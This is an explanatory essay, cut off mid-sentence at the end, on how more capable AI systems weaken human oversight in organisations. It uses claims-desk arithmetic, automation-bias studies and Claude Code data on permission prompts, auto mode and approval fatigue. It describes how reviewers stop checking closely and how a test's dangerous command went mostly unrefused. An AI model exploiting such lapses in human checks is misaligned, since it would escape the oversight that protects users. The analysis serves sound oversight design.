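# How more capable AI systems change human oversight and over-reliance in organisations

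## Human oversight, over-reliance and AI capability defined

Human oversight of an AI system means people monitoring, checking, correcting or stopping what the system does. Insurers, hospitals, banks and software firms use it because their systems are usually right but still make errors that cause someone to lose money, treatment or a job. As those systems improve, the case for checking every output weakens, since a reviewer finds fewer errors in the same hour. Reviewers may also check less closely, as people tend to do after seeing a long run of correct outputs. An organisation that installs a better system can therefore end up with far fewer errors than before, or about as many, depending on how its checking changes.

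*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) treats oversight as a deliberate activity. Someone must be assigned, trained and equipped to intervene, and the oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe. A manager's signature on every file does not meet that standard if it never changes a decision. This is nominal review, meaning checking that exists in the procedure but rarely changes an outcome, even when the AI is wrong.

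### Three arrangements on a claims desk

An insurer might use an AI system to read household claims, with their photographs and invoices, and recommend paying, refusing or asking for more documents. The insurer can have a claims handler open each file and approve the decision before a letter goes out. This lets the handler stop a wrong refusal from reaching the claimant, but every additional claim requires more labour.

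The system can also decide claims by itself while a handler monitors it. The handler sees decisions as the system makes them, gets an alert when one is unusually large, and can halt or reverse a decision. One person can cover many more claims this way, but has to notice problems in time to act.

In the lightest arrangement, a manager sets rules, for instance that the system may settle any claim under £1,000, and reviews refusal rates, complaints and successful appeals once a month instead of checking individual claims. The manager will not catch a single wrongly refused claim, but may notice that the system refuses water-damage claims from one town twice as often as from the next, which a handler reading one file at a time would probably never see.

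Gaube and colleagues call work on single outputs real-time oversight, which covers both the handler who approves claims and the one who watches. They call work on aggregates systemic oversight, where people intervene by retraining or redesigning the system or changing the rules. A further layer is for compliance officers, who enforce regulations and contracts. The layers can coexist, and one person can work in two of them. For example, a handler might correct a file and also report that the same mistake keeps recurring. An insurer that moves from approving each claim to reviewing totals therefore changes which errors it can see, as well as how many hours it spends.

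Whichever arrangement the insurer picks, the overseer needs to have the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and a practical way to act at that moment. A handler who sees the recommendation without the photographs lacks the information to check it. One who spots an error but needs two more signatures to overturn the recommendation may well let it stand.

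### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Gaube and colleagues rank the aims of oversight by how demanding they are. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding, and synergy is the most demanding. In synergy, the person and the system together do better than either alone, which requires the person to overrule wrong outputs and accept correct ones.

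People miss that target in two ways. Over-reliance means accepting an AI output that the person should have rejected or checked. Under-reliance means rejecting or redoing an AI output that was correct. An organisation has to measure both, because the obvious single figures do not distinguish between them.

Suppose the claims system gets 90 of 100 claims right. One handler accepts all 100 recommendations and makes 90 correct decisions. A second handler catches all ten errors but wrongly overturns ten correct recommendations, and so also makes 90 correct decisions. Accuracy alone doesn't show that the first relies on the system too much and the second too little. A warning to be more sceptical would help the first handler and make the second worse. The rate of agreement with the AI has the same limitation. A handler who overturns only the ten wrong recommendations agrees with the system 90%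 of the time, and so does one who overturns ten correct recommendations and accepts every error.

Studies differ in how they measure reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance on AI advice objectively. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight reported under-reliance. About ten used a newer pair of measures that covers both but requires people to decide alone before seeing the AI's advice. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite wrong advice.

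The order matters because a handler whose final decision matches a wrong AI output may have known better and deferred to it, or may already have held the same mistaken view. On a working claims desk, the handler normally sees the recommendation first, so there is no record of which happened.

### Automation bias and complacency

The term "over-reliance" describes what happened to an output without specifying the cause. In a paper on the use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as over-reliance, which they said can lead to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Later researchers have kept roughly that division, calling the first complacency and the second automation bias.

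Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over contrary information. Skitka's *Automation*, a report on five studies for NASA's Ames Research Center, divides its effects into two types of error. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong directive without verifying it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a claims handler refuses a claim because the system has marked the policy as lapsed, although the file contains proof of payment. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a forged invoice goes through because no fraud alert appeared.

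The first of the five studies measured both errors. Eighty students flew simulated flights, using a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. Skitka had told these students that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments were always accurate. On average, they still missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without the aid, and followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

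The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. They guessed that it was right about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94% for both announcements and instructions, so blind faith does not explain their reliance well. The aid also helped them. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without it.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has usually been right. It differs from automation bias, which concerns what a person concludes or fails to notice. A complacent handler may do no damage for weeks because the system makes no errors. An error of commission does not require inattention, since someone can read the contrary evidence and discount it. Complacency and automation bias overlap most clearly when a handler stops looking and so misses whatever the system did not flag. The review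 *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency where people had several tasks at once and manual work competed with the automated task for their attention. Skitka's students were in a similar position, since they were busy with the joystick.

### Error rate, catch rate and residual error

The AI error rate, p, is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, q, is the share of those errors that review finds and corrects. As a first approximation, the residual error, the share of outputs still wrong after review, is p(1 − q).

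With p = 5% and q = 60%, the claims system gets 50 of every 1,000 claims wrong. Handlers correct 30 of those and 20 go out wrong, a residual error of 2%. If a new version halves p to 2.5% and handlers check as well as before, the residual error also halves, to 1%. If q instead drops to 20%, the residual error stays at 2% and claimants don't benefit from the upgrade. If the insurer stops checking the new version's work, the residual error rises slightly, to 2.5%, but the insurer saves all the labour of checking. A system with p = 1% and no checking would leave fewer errors than the original system did with its handlers.

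Under-reliance can lead reviewers to turn a correct output into a wrong one, which the formula assumes never happens. If r is the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil, total error becomes p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r, and review reduces error only when pq is larger than (1 − p)r. For a given q, a more accurate system therefore requires a lower r for review to help. If q is 60% and handlers spoil 1% of correct decisions, then at p = 5% they remove errors from 3% of claims and add errors to just under 1%. At p = 1%, they remove errors from 0.6% of claims and still add errors to about 1%, so review does net harm.

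Skitka's figures are close to that line. The aid was wrong on 12 of 100 events, and the students got about 5.6 of those right, a catch rate of 47%. But they also failed on about 5 of the 88 events where the aid was right. An automatic system that followed every prompt would have scored 88, compared with 88.67 for the students and the aid together. A check can therefore catch nearly half the errors and barely improve the total. The students were working at a crowded screen, and some of their failures were probably button-pressing mistakes, so the result is weak evidence about trained claims handlers.

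An insurer's ordinary records show how often handlers correct the system, but not p or q themselves. If handlers change only wrong outputs, the correction rate is pq. A rate of 1% could mean that the system is wrong 1% of the time and handlers catch every error, or that it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch a tenth of the errors. Telling these cases apart requires a sample of claims with known answers. An organisation also has to track severity separately, because the residual error gives a £40 overpayment the same weight as a wrongful refusal after a house fire.

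### Capability and reliability

Much of the news about AI progress is about capability, meaning how hard a task a system can do. The error rate p depends on reliability, meaning how often the system succeeds at the tasks it is given. The best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR defines as the length of task a system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

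A system fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its 50% time horizon, however long that horizon grows. METR (2026) warned that people cannot necessarily delegate all tasks shorter than the horizon, because some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. An insurer most needs a 99% horizon, but current tests do not supply one. METR estimated that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, with far fewer than one faulty task in a hundred. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the tasks would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design.

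Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured reliability more directly, and in a broader sense than success rate alone. They studied AI agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools, without a person directing each step. They asked whether an agent gives the same result on repeated runs, copes with rephrased instructions and technical faults, and can tell when it is likely to be wrong. (They scored the severity of failures separately, so that an average could not hide a rare disaster.)

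Consistency shows why the broader sense matters. The consistency score for each task is (2s − 1)², where s is the share of repeated runs that succeed. It is 1 for a task the agent always or never solves and 0 for one it solves half the time. Two agents that both succeed 80% of the time can therefore score differently. An agent that always fails on the same fifth of tasks and solves the rest scores 1, while an agent with a 20% chance of failing on any task scores 0.36. An insurer could learn which claims to keep away from the first agent but not from the second, which is equally likely to fail on any claim.

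Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on simulated customer-service tasks and hardly at all on a test of general assistance. Agents' confidence came to match their success rate better, and recent models broke fewer rules, but agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on every attempt. The newest of the 15 models date from mid-2026, and two benchmarks are a narrow base for judging the trend. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system, and this conclusion does not depend on the exact trend.

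An organisation could easily confuse the two properties. For example, a claims manager who watches the system work through a complex liability dispute might conclude that it can also handle claims for broken windows. That inference would usually be sound for a human adjuster, because people who master hard cases have mostly stopped failing at easy ones. For an AI system, the manager also needs to know its error rate on the insurer's own routine claims, which neither a single impressive result nor a rising benchmark score provides.

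### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The idea that better automation can make the human part of the work harder is much older than these systems. The classic account is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about process plants with examples from flight decks. Bainbridge argues that designers who see the operator as unreliable try to replace the operator with automation, but leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it is not working.

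Taking over manual control requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with few actions and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced operator makes the output swing around the target. Someone who used to run the plant by hand and now only monitors it may have become inexperienced. Yet operators usually take over when something has gone wrong and the job requires more skill than average. They also lack a current picture of the plant. Operators of manual plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one.

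Monitoring an automated plant is no easier. Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not effectively watch a display where very little happened for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that operators must judge whether the computer is doing its job properly, even though it was installed because it does that job better than they do. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". At best, operators can judge whether the computer's decisions look acceptable.

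Bainbridge's remedies included giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift, simulator practice, and alarms to direct their attention. She argued against artificially raising the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommended automatic protection with no human involved, or not building the plant if such protection was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Her last irony is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in training people.

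The paper's argument draws on other people's studies and concerns control rooms, where an operator may have minutes to act. Like the operator, a claims handler has difficulty spotting rare errors, needs practice, and has the awkward task of judging a system that usually performs better than they do. But the handler may not face the same urgency, because they can put a file aside, call the claimant and return to it later. Bainbridge concluded that people can be impressive problem solvers without time pressure but are less effective under it, so how much of the argument applies to an office depends heavily on how much time a handler has for each file.

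## Why organisations remove checks as AI improves

An insurer decides how long a handler can spend checking each file partly on the basis of cost. It pays for every minute of checking, and once the AI's error rate is low enough, it spends more on checking than it would lose to the errors caught.

### The break-even rule

Let L be the loss from one error and c the cost of reviewing one output. The output is wrong with probability p, and the reviewer catches an error with probability q, so the average review prevents a loss of p × q × L. Review pays when

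p × q × L > c.

A hypothetical Irish insurer pays €5 for each review of an AI system's decision on a claim, which takes a handler about ten minutes. Handlers catch 60% of errors, and a wrong decision costs €2,000. If the AI system is wrong on 5% of claims, the average review prevents €60 of losses, twelve times what it costs. If a new version is wrong on 0.2% of claims, the average review prevents €2.40, and the insurer loses €2.60 on every claim it checks. Review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.42%, or one claim in 240. At 0.2%, review would save money only if a wrong decision cost more than about €4,170.

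Better or worse reviewers would not change the answer in these cases. At a 0.2% error rate, a handler who caught every error would prevent €4 of losses per claim, still less than the €5 review. At 5%, a careless handler who caught only one error in ten would prevent €10. Handlers also overturn some correct decisions, which the rule leaves out. If they do this to one correct decision in a thousand, at €2,000 each, it costs about €2 per claim. The benefit of review at 0.2% then falls to about 40 cents per claim, far below the €5 it costs, so an insurer can drop the check at that error rate without being complacent.

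The result depends on whose losses the insurer counts. A wrongly refused claim costs the claimant €2,000, but the insurer keeps that money unless the claimant appeals. If the insurer expects to bear only a quarter of the loss, it will use L = €500 and stop checking once the error rate falls below 1.67%. At that rate, each €5 review still prevents an average of €20 in losses when everyone's losses are counted.

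The insurer also has to know the error rate, p, and a few weeks without apparent problems don't establish it. To be 95% confident that p is below 0.42%, the insurer would need to audit about 720 randomly chosen claims and find no errors. The audit would have to be more thorough than ordinary review, which misses 40% of errors. Many organisations can't do this yet. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey in which 62% of IT professionals used agents to diagnose outages and 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. Removing the check makes errors even harder to measure, because reviewers' corrections are often the only regular evidence of them. If storms bring in a kind of claim that the system handles badly, p may rise above the break-even point without anyone noticing.

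### Fewer errors per decision, more errors in total

Suppose the insurer used the old system on 1,000 claims a month. The system made errors on 5% of them, or 50 claims, and the handlers missed 20 of those errors. The new system is cheap to run without reviewers, so the insurer uses it on 50,000 claims a month. At an error rate of 0.2%, 100 claimants a month receive a wrong decision. That is five times as many as before, even though the share of claims decided wrongly has fallen from 2% to 0.2%.

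Whether this is a step backwards depends on how the insurer dealt with the other 49,000 claims before. If handlers decided them by hand and got 2% wrong, they made 980 errors a month, and the new arrangement has cut total errors from 1,000 to 100. If the insurer used to pay small claims without examining them and now screens every one, most of the 100 errors are new.

Restoring review for all 50,000 claims would cost €250,000 a month and prevent 60 errors worth €120,000, so it is still not worthwhile under the rule. But the rule counts each error as a separate €2,000 loss. This is a fair approximation for human handlers, whose mistakes differ from one person to the next, but a single AI system can repeat the same mistake in every similar file. A hundred wrong refusals of flood claims in the same town could lead to a regulator's investigation and a group lawsuit, and cost far more than €200,000.

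An insurer that can tell in advance which claims are difficult could check only those. An average error rate of 0.2% might consist of 1.5% on the most difficult tenth of claims and about 0.06% on the rest. Reviewing the difficult tenth would cost €25,000 a month and catch 45 errors, worth €90,000. Reviewing the rest would cost €225,000 and catch 15. The insurer could therefore remove 90% of its checks and keep three quarters of their benefit.

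### Larger tasks, waiting time and competition

As an AI system improves, organisations give it bigger jobs, where mistakes usually do more harm. An insurer that trusts its system to settle claims for broken windows may next let it settle claims for house fires, or let it release payments as well as recommend them.

The best data on this come from software development. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software, which includes deploying programs and configuring live systems, rose from 14% to 21%. Mistakes in a live system may reach customers immediately, which leaves less time to catch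 them than there is with bugs in a draft.

Anthropic estimated these values from what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, and it calls the prices coarse. They are also a poor guide to L, because a freelancer might charge €50 to change a setting that, if wrong, takes an online shop down for a day. Still, a 27% rise would take the insurer's L from €2,000 to €2,540, well below the €4,170 at which review would again be worth its cost.

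Larger tasks also raise c. In Anthropic's data, Claude took about ten actions and wrote about 2,400 words on average between a user's prompt and its next stop. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so a reviewer has to reconstruct choices that no person made. The error rate is also unlikely to stay at 0.2% on harder work. A rule worked out for small tasks therefore can't simply be applied to large ones, because every term in it has probably changed.

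Human checks delay work as well as adding to the wage bill. If a person spends eight hours on a task and a colleague spends half an hour checking it, the check takes up 6% of the total time. If an AI agent does the same task in 20 minutes, the same check takes up 60%, and review takes up even more if the agent has to wait for a reviewer. Review hours are limited, so people become the bottleneck as agents get faster.

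In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated checker replaces most requests for approval, so users spend less time waiting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the mode at business customers that adopted it ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, runs research agents in this mode overnight, and the finished changes are ready for review in the morning. The 25% figure does not come from a randomised comparison, and the keenest users may both write more code and switch modes sooner, which would inflate it. Somebody also has to review the additional pull requests, which may offset some of the time saved.

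Competition can lead an organisation to remove more checks than it would if it considered only its own costs and benefits. A rival that has dropped its checks can charge less or answer claimants the same day. The savings appear in this quarter's accounts, while the errors emerge later through complaints and appeals, or never come to light because claimants give up. A manager who wants to keep a worthwhile check then has to justify a visible cost by pointing to losses that did not happen. This explanation is based on incentives, and the data on delegation do not separate competition from the other reasons for dropping checks.

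### Delegation in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed record of people giving up checks. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default, but they could turn on full auto-approve to let the agent act without asking. People with fewer than 50 sessions used this setting in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

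Growing trust may not explain all of that increase. Anthropic notes that the default pushed new users towards approving each action, so some may have taken time to set up the tool to their liking. People who distrusted it may also have stopped using it before their 750th session.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw the agent, but had moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. A claims handler might similarly stop approving every letter and start monitoring decisions as they go out.

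Interruptions increased partly because of the change of method. Someone who approves every action can refuse one at the prompt, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks. Many interruptions had little to do with errors. In a sample of 500,000, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% users already had enough help to carry on alone. The interruption rate is reasonable evidence that people were still present, but it doesn't measure what share of the agent's errors they caught.

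Anthropic's data on its staff provide a better test because they cover results as well as interventions. From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the staff's most difficult tasks doubled. Inattention alone would have reduced interventions without improving the success rate, so the drop in interventions looks like a sensible response to fewer errors. However, Claude itself classified which sessions were successful, and employees of the firm that builds the agent are unusually well placed to judge when to trust it.

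Anthropic examined individual tool calls, such as running a command or sending a message, by agents that customers had built on its models. It found some human involvement in 87% of calls made for the simplest tasks but only 67% of those made for complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If complex work has a higher error rate and more serious errors, people are removing checks where they are most useful. But complex work isn't necessarily dangerous. A failed attempt to write a compiler, for example, may hurt nobody, and only 0.8% of all the actions looked irreversible.

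By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without a permission prompt, according to Anthropic's August announcement about auto mode. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Almost all of these users had granted very broad access. Five per cent of active users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent, since a program can do nearly anything a command can.

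Other users turned the prompts off more directly. About 62% had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. These figures are not a continuation of the February series, because they cover different settings and mix new and experienced users.

Standing permissions fit the break-even rule poorly, because under the rule a user would weigh p and L for each action, or at least each type of action. A user who permits all Python programs while tidying up a test project has also permitted one that deletes customer records six months later. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which would keep the check where L is large.

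### Capability and accumulated trust

Greater model capability may not fully explain why people delegate more to AI. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked in each turn before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. This growth was steady, whereas Anthropic would have expected jumps when new models came out if capability alone drove the change. Its other possible explanations are that heavy users built up trust, that they set more ambitious tasks and that the product itself improved.

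The steady rise is evidence against the idea that users read about a new model and give it more work the same week. It is weaker evidence against capability as an underlying cause. People learn what a model can do by using it, so a sudden improvement could change behaviour gradually, and Anthropic's seven-day rolling average would smooth out some of any jump. Correct output is also the most obvious source of trust. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled, so the measure depends on who is using the product as well as on how much each person trusts it.

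Anthropic argues that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites, among other evidence, METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, whereas even the longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure measures human working time, and METR notes that agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do. Forty-two minutes of agent work could therefore correspond to several hours of human work, which would close much of the apparent gap.

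METR's time horizon and the longest turns grew at a broadly similar pace that autumn. METR put the horizon at about two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which it added to its chart in August 2025, and at roughly twice that for Opus 4.5, which it added in December. The longest turns nearly doubled between late September and early January. Two models from different companies are too few to link the trends, and METR's later measurements are harder to use. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in November Kinniment and colleagues reported that capabilities were improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

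But these horizons mark 50% success, and the insurer in the example could not drop its checks until p fell below 0.42%. The 50% rate is also an average over tasks that can differ widely in reliability. METR reports that on tasks close to GPT-5's horizon, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. An organisation that knew which of its tasks fell into the reliable third could stop checking those long before the average success rate looked safe.

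METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to grow along a similar trend, because its 50% and 80% horizons have grown that way. If so, the error rate on any fixed task should keep falling, and checks will stop being worthwhile on one task after another. But equal multiples of the horizon may not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then climbed steadily. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

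OpenAI's use of agents shows how far delegation can go while people still judge the results. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI reported that its researchers' agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. It considered them able to carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decided which results to pursue, and in November OpenAI described the agents' performance as uneven. On tasks as long as an agent's 50% horizon, where half the attempts fail, there is little reason to stop checking. If reviewers catch 60% of the failures, a check saves more than it costs whenever a failure costs more than about 3.3 times as much as the check. Many of those failures are presumably obvious, which makes checking even cheaper.

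Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasters' estimates of AI time horizons, the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecasters had extrapolated their estimates from a general index of AI capability. At 80% success, their horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam criticises these extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, and METR already warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. A manager who treats the published horizon as the length of job that no longer needs checking will still remove the check far too early.

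### What firms report

Surveys cover more than coding tools, though most record what managers report or intend, and they show considerable caution. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) discusses an academic survey, led by Melissa Pan, of more than 300 teams with agents in production. Reliability was the teams' main difficulty, and developers responded by keeping agents simple. About 68% of the agents ran for fewer than ten steps before a person had to step in. In this survey, reliability does seem to determine how much people delegate, as the break-even rule would predict.

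By autumn 2026, 90% of organisations in a Riverbed survey planned to pursue autonomous IT operations, but 77% still required human approval (The Agile Brand Guide, *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT*, 2026). Riverbed sells software for monitoring IT systems, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and requiring approval does not guarantee that anyone reads what they approve. *Enterprises aren't quite sold on autonomous IT operations* (Kobie, 2026), published the same month, reported that people with technical skills were the most pessimistic about autonomous AI, so the enthusiasm seems to come more from those further away from the systems.

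The clearest sign of firms pulling back from removing checks comes from VentureBeat, a technology news outlet that surveys its readers and panel members. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) compares its July and August results. Among respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents, the share that allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, fell from 75% to 56%. The share that expected to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

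Those numbers do not fit a trend in which capable AI steadily displaces human checks. But the August survey had only 140 respondents, about 118 of them at organisations with autonomous agents. Even with a random sample of that size, the 56% would have a margin of error of about nine points either way, and these respondents chose to take part. VentureBeat also surveyed different groups in the two months, and August's included more people with the final say on AI purchases (53%, compared with 44%). This change does not explain the fall, since the figure for those decision-makers fell even further, from 88% to 61%.

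The series had been rising before it fell. Machine Learning Times reported that in an earlier round, two thirds of firms allowed unreviewed changes or were working towards doing so, although only one in twenty fully trusted automated tests. Large organisations do not usually redesign how they release software from one month to the next, so some of the rise and fall probably reflects changes in who responded.

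It is unclear whether bad experience explains the August retreat. Among respondents whose organisations test agents before release, 61% had seen an agent or AI feature pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year. But in the July results from VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, firms that had suffered such a failure were the most likely to be taking humans out of the loop. These may be the firms that use agents most, and so have had both more failures and more checks to remove.

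Most firms that had dropped human review by August had done so only in limited cases. Of the organisations with autonomous agents, 32% let some production changes through unreviewed, but only for specific low-risk agents or changes. Plumb reported that 30% of respondents expected their reliability spending to grow most in human review workflows over the next year. This was the most common answer, ahead of automated testing at 21%.

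## Why reviewers check less when the AI is usually right

Spending money on human review achieves little if the reviewers have stopped looking closely. The catch rate, q, can fall even when an organisation keeps every check in its procedures, because reviewers also learn that the AI is usually right.

### The reviewer's own break-even point

A claims handler who checks 40 files a day and catches 60% of the AI system's errors will find about six errors in a working week if the system is wrong on 5% of claims, but only about one a month if it is wrong on 0.2%. Each check takes just as long at the lower error rate, and the handler nearly always finds that the AI was right.

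*Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a Harvard Business School working paper by Dell'Acqua, models the reviewer's choice. A recruiter receives an AI system's assessment of a job candidate and can either follow it or make the effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good enough. A correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter, and the effort of checking subtracts C from that. If the AI has a chance e of being wrong about this candidate, following it is worth 1 − e on average, and checking is worth 1 − C. The recruiter therefore checks only when e is larger than C. This is the insurer's break-even rule with q and L both set to 1, except that the recruiter applies it and counts their own effort instead of the employer's money.

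Suppose C, the effort of checking, is 0.2. If the AI is wrong 25% of the time, the recruiter checks and always decides correctly. If a better AI is wrong 15% of the time, the recruiter follows it and decides correctly only 85% of the time, so the better AI makes decisions worse. The recruiter still gains, because the average decision is worth 0.85 to them without checking, compared with 0.8 after the effort of checking. Dell'Acqua shows that accuracy in the model is U-shaped as the AI improves. It is perfect when the AI is useless, because the recruiter always checks, and when the AI never errs, but lower in between.

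In Dell'Acqua's model, a recruiter who makes the effort is never wrong. He chose this assumption for mathematical simplicity and expects the same tension in a more realistic version, but the model's results depend heavily on it. If recruiters who checked were right only 80% of the time, they would do better to follow an AI that is right 85% of the time, even if checking took no effort.

People describe their own behaviour in similar terms. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without much thought. One checked a system's work at first but stopped "once I know it is doing a good job". Others checked only high-stakes work, or checked less when in a hurry. Much of this is consistent with the break-even rule. But some people had not noticed they were checking less until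 something went wrong. One of them, for example, found that an AI system had cited an article that did not exist.

Reviewers also misjudge the error rate, because they see only the errors they catch. If the AI is wrong on 5% of the 200 claims a handler reviews each week, it makes ten errors. A handler whose catch rate drops from 60% to 20% then finds two of them instead of six. The AI seems three times as reliable, although it has not changed, and the handler sees even less reason to look closely.

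### Complacency in flight simulators

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, measured this effect long before AI systems handled claims. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions and missed some of them. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

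After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those whose routine varied in reliability. This was true even though some of the constant routines were consistently poor, so people seem to respond to how steady an automated system is as well as how good it is. When participants only had to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability. When they also had other work, they gave their attention to the tasks that visibly needed it.

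Experience offers limited protection against complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the 2010 review, found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. An insurer therefore can't assume that its most senior handlers are immune, particularly if they review the AI's decisions between phone calls.

### Approval as a habit

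Reviewing a coding agent's actions can be extremely repetitive. A developer who had not turned off Claude Code's permission prompts could face dozens or hundreds of them a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts and described how "approval fatigue" leads people to stop paying close attention. By August 2026, Anthropic put the acceptance rate at 97%.

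Users are much more critical of Claude's plans than of its permission prompts, rejecting 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan usually comes before the work starts, and a user can object to it simply because they wanted something else. A permission prompt interrupts a job the user wants finished and covers one technical command among many. This suggests that users' scrutiny depends on what they are asked to approve and how often.

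To measure how closely people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester chose. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

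The drop from 17% to 5% fits the idea that approval becomes a habit. But about five in six testers approved the command even early in a session, so habits formed during the session can explain only a small part of the failure. Testers may have brought the habit from earlier work, or not understood the command. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 prompts may have been fast clickers from the start.

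The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command would have done them no harm. A developer whose own company's database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make auto mode the default, and that mode's automated checker blocked far more of the same commands. Anthropic had conceded in an earlier article that the checker is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action. The 13.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of q for careful developers working on important systems, but it is better evidence that people can approve a prompt without considering what they are approving.

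### Approval rates and catch rates

An approval rate of 97% looks like nominal review, but it is also what excellent reviewers would produce if 97% of the commands were acceptable. Like an insurer's correction rate, it is compatible with very different values of q, as these hypothetical cases show:

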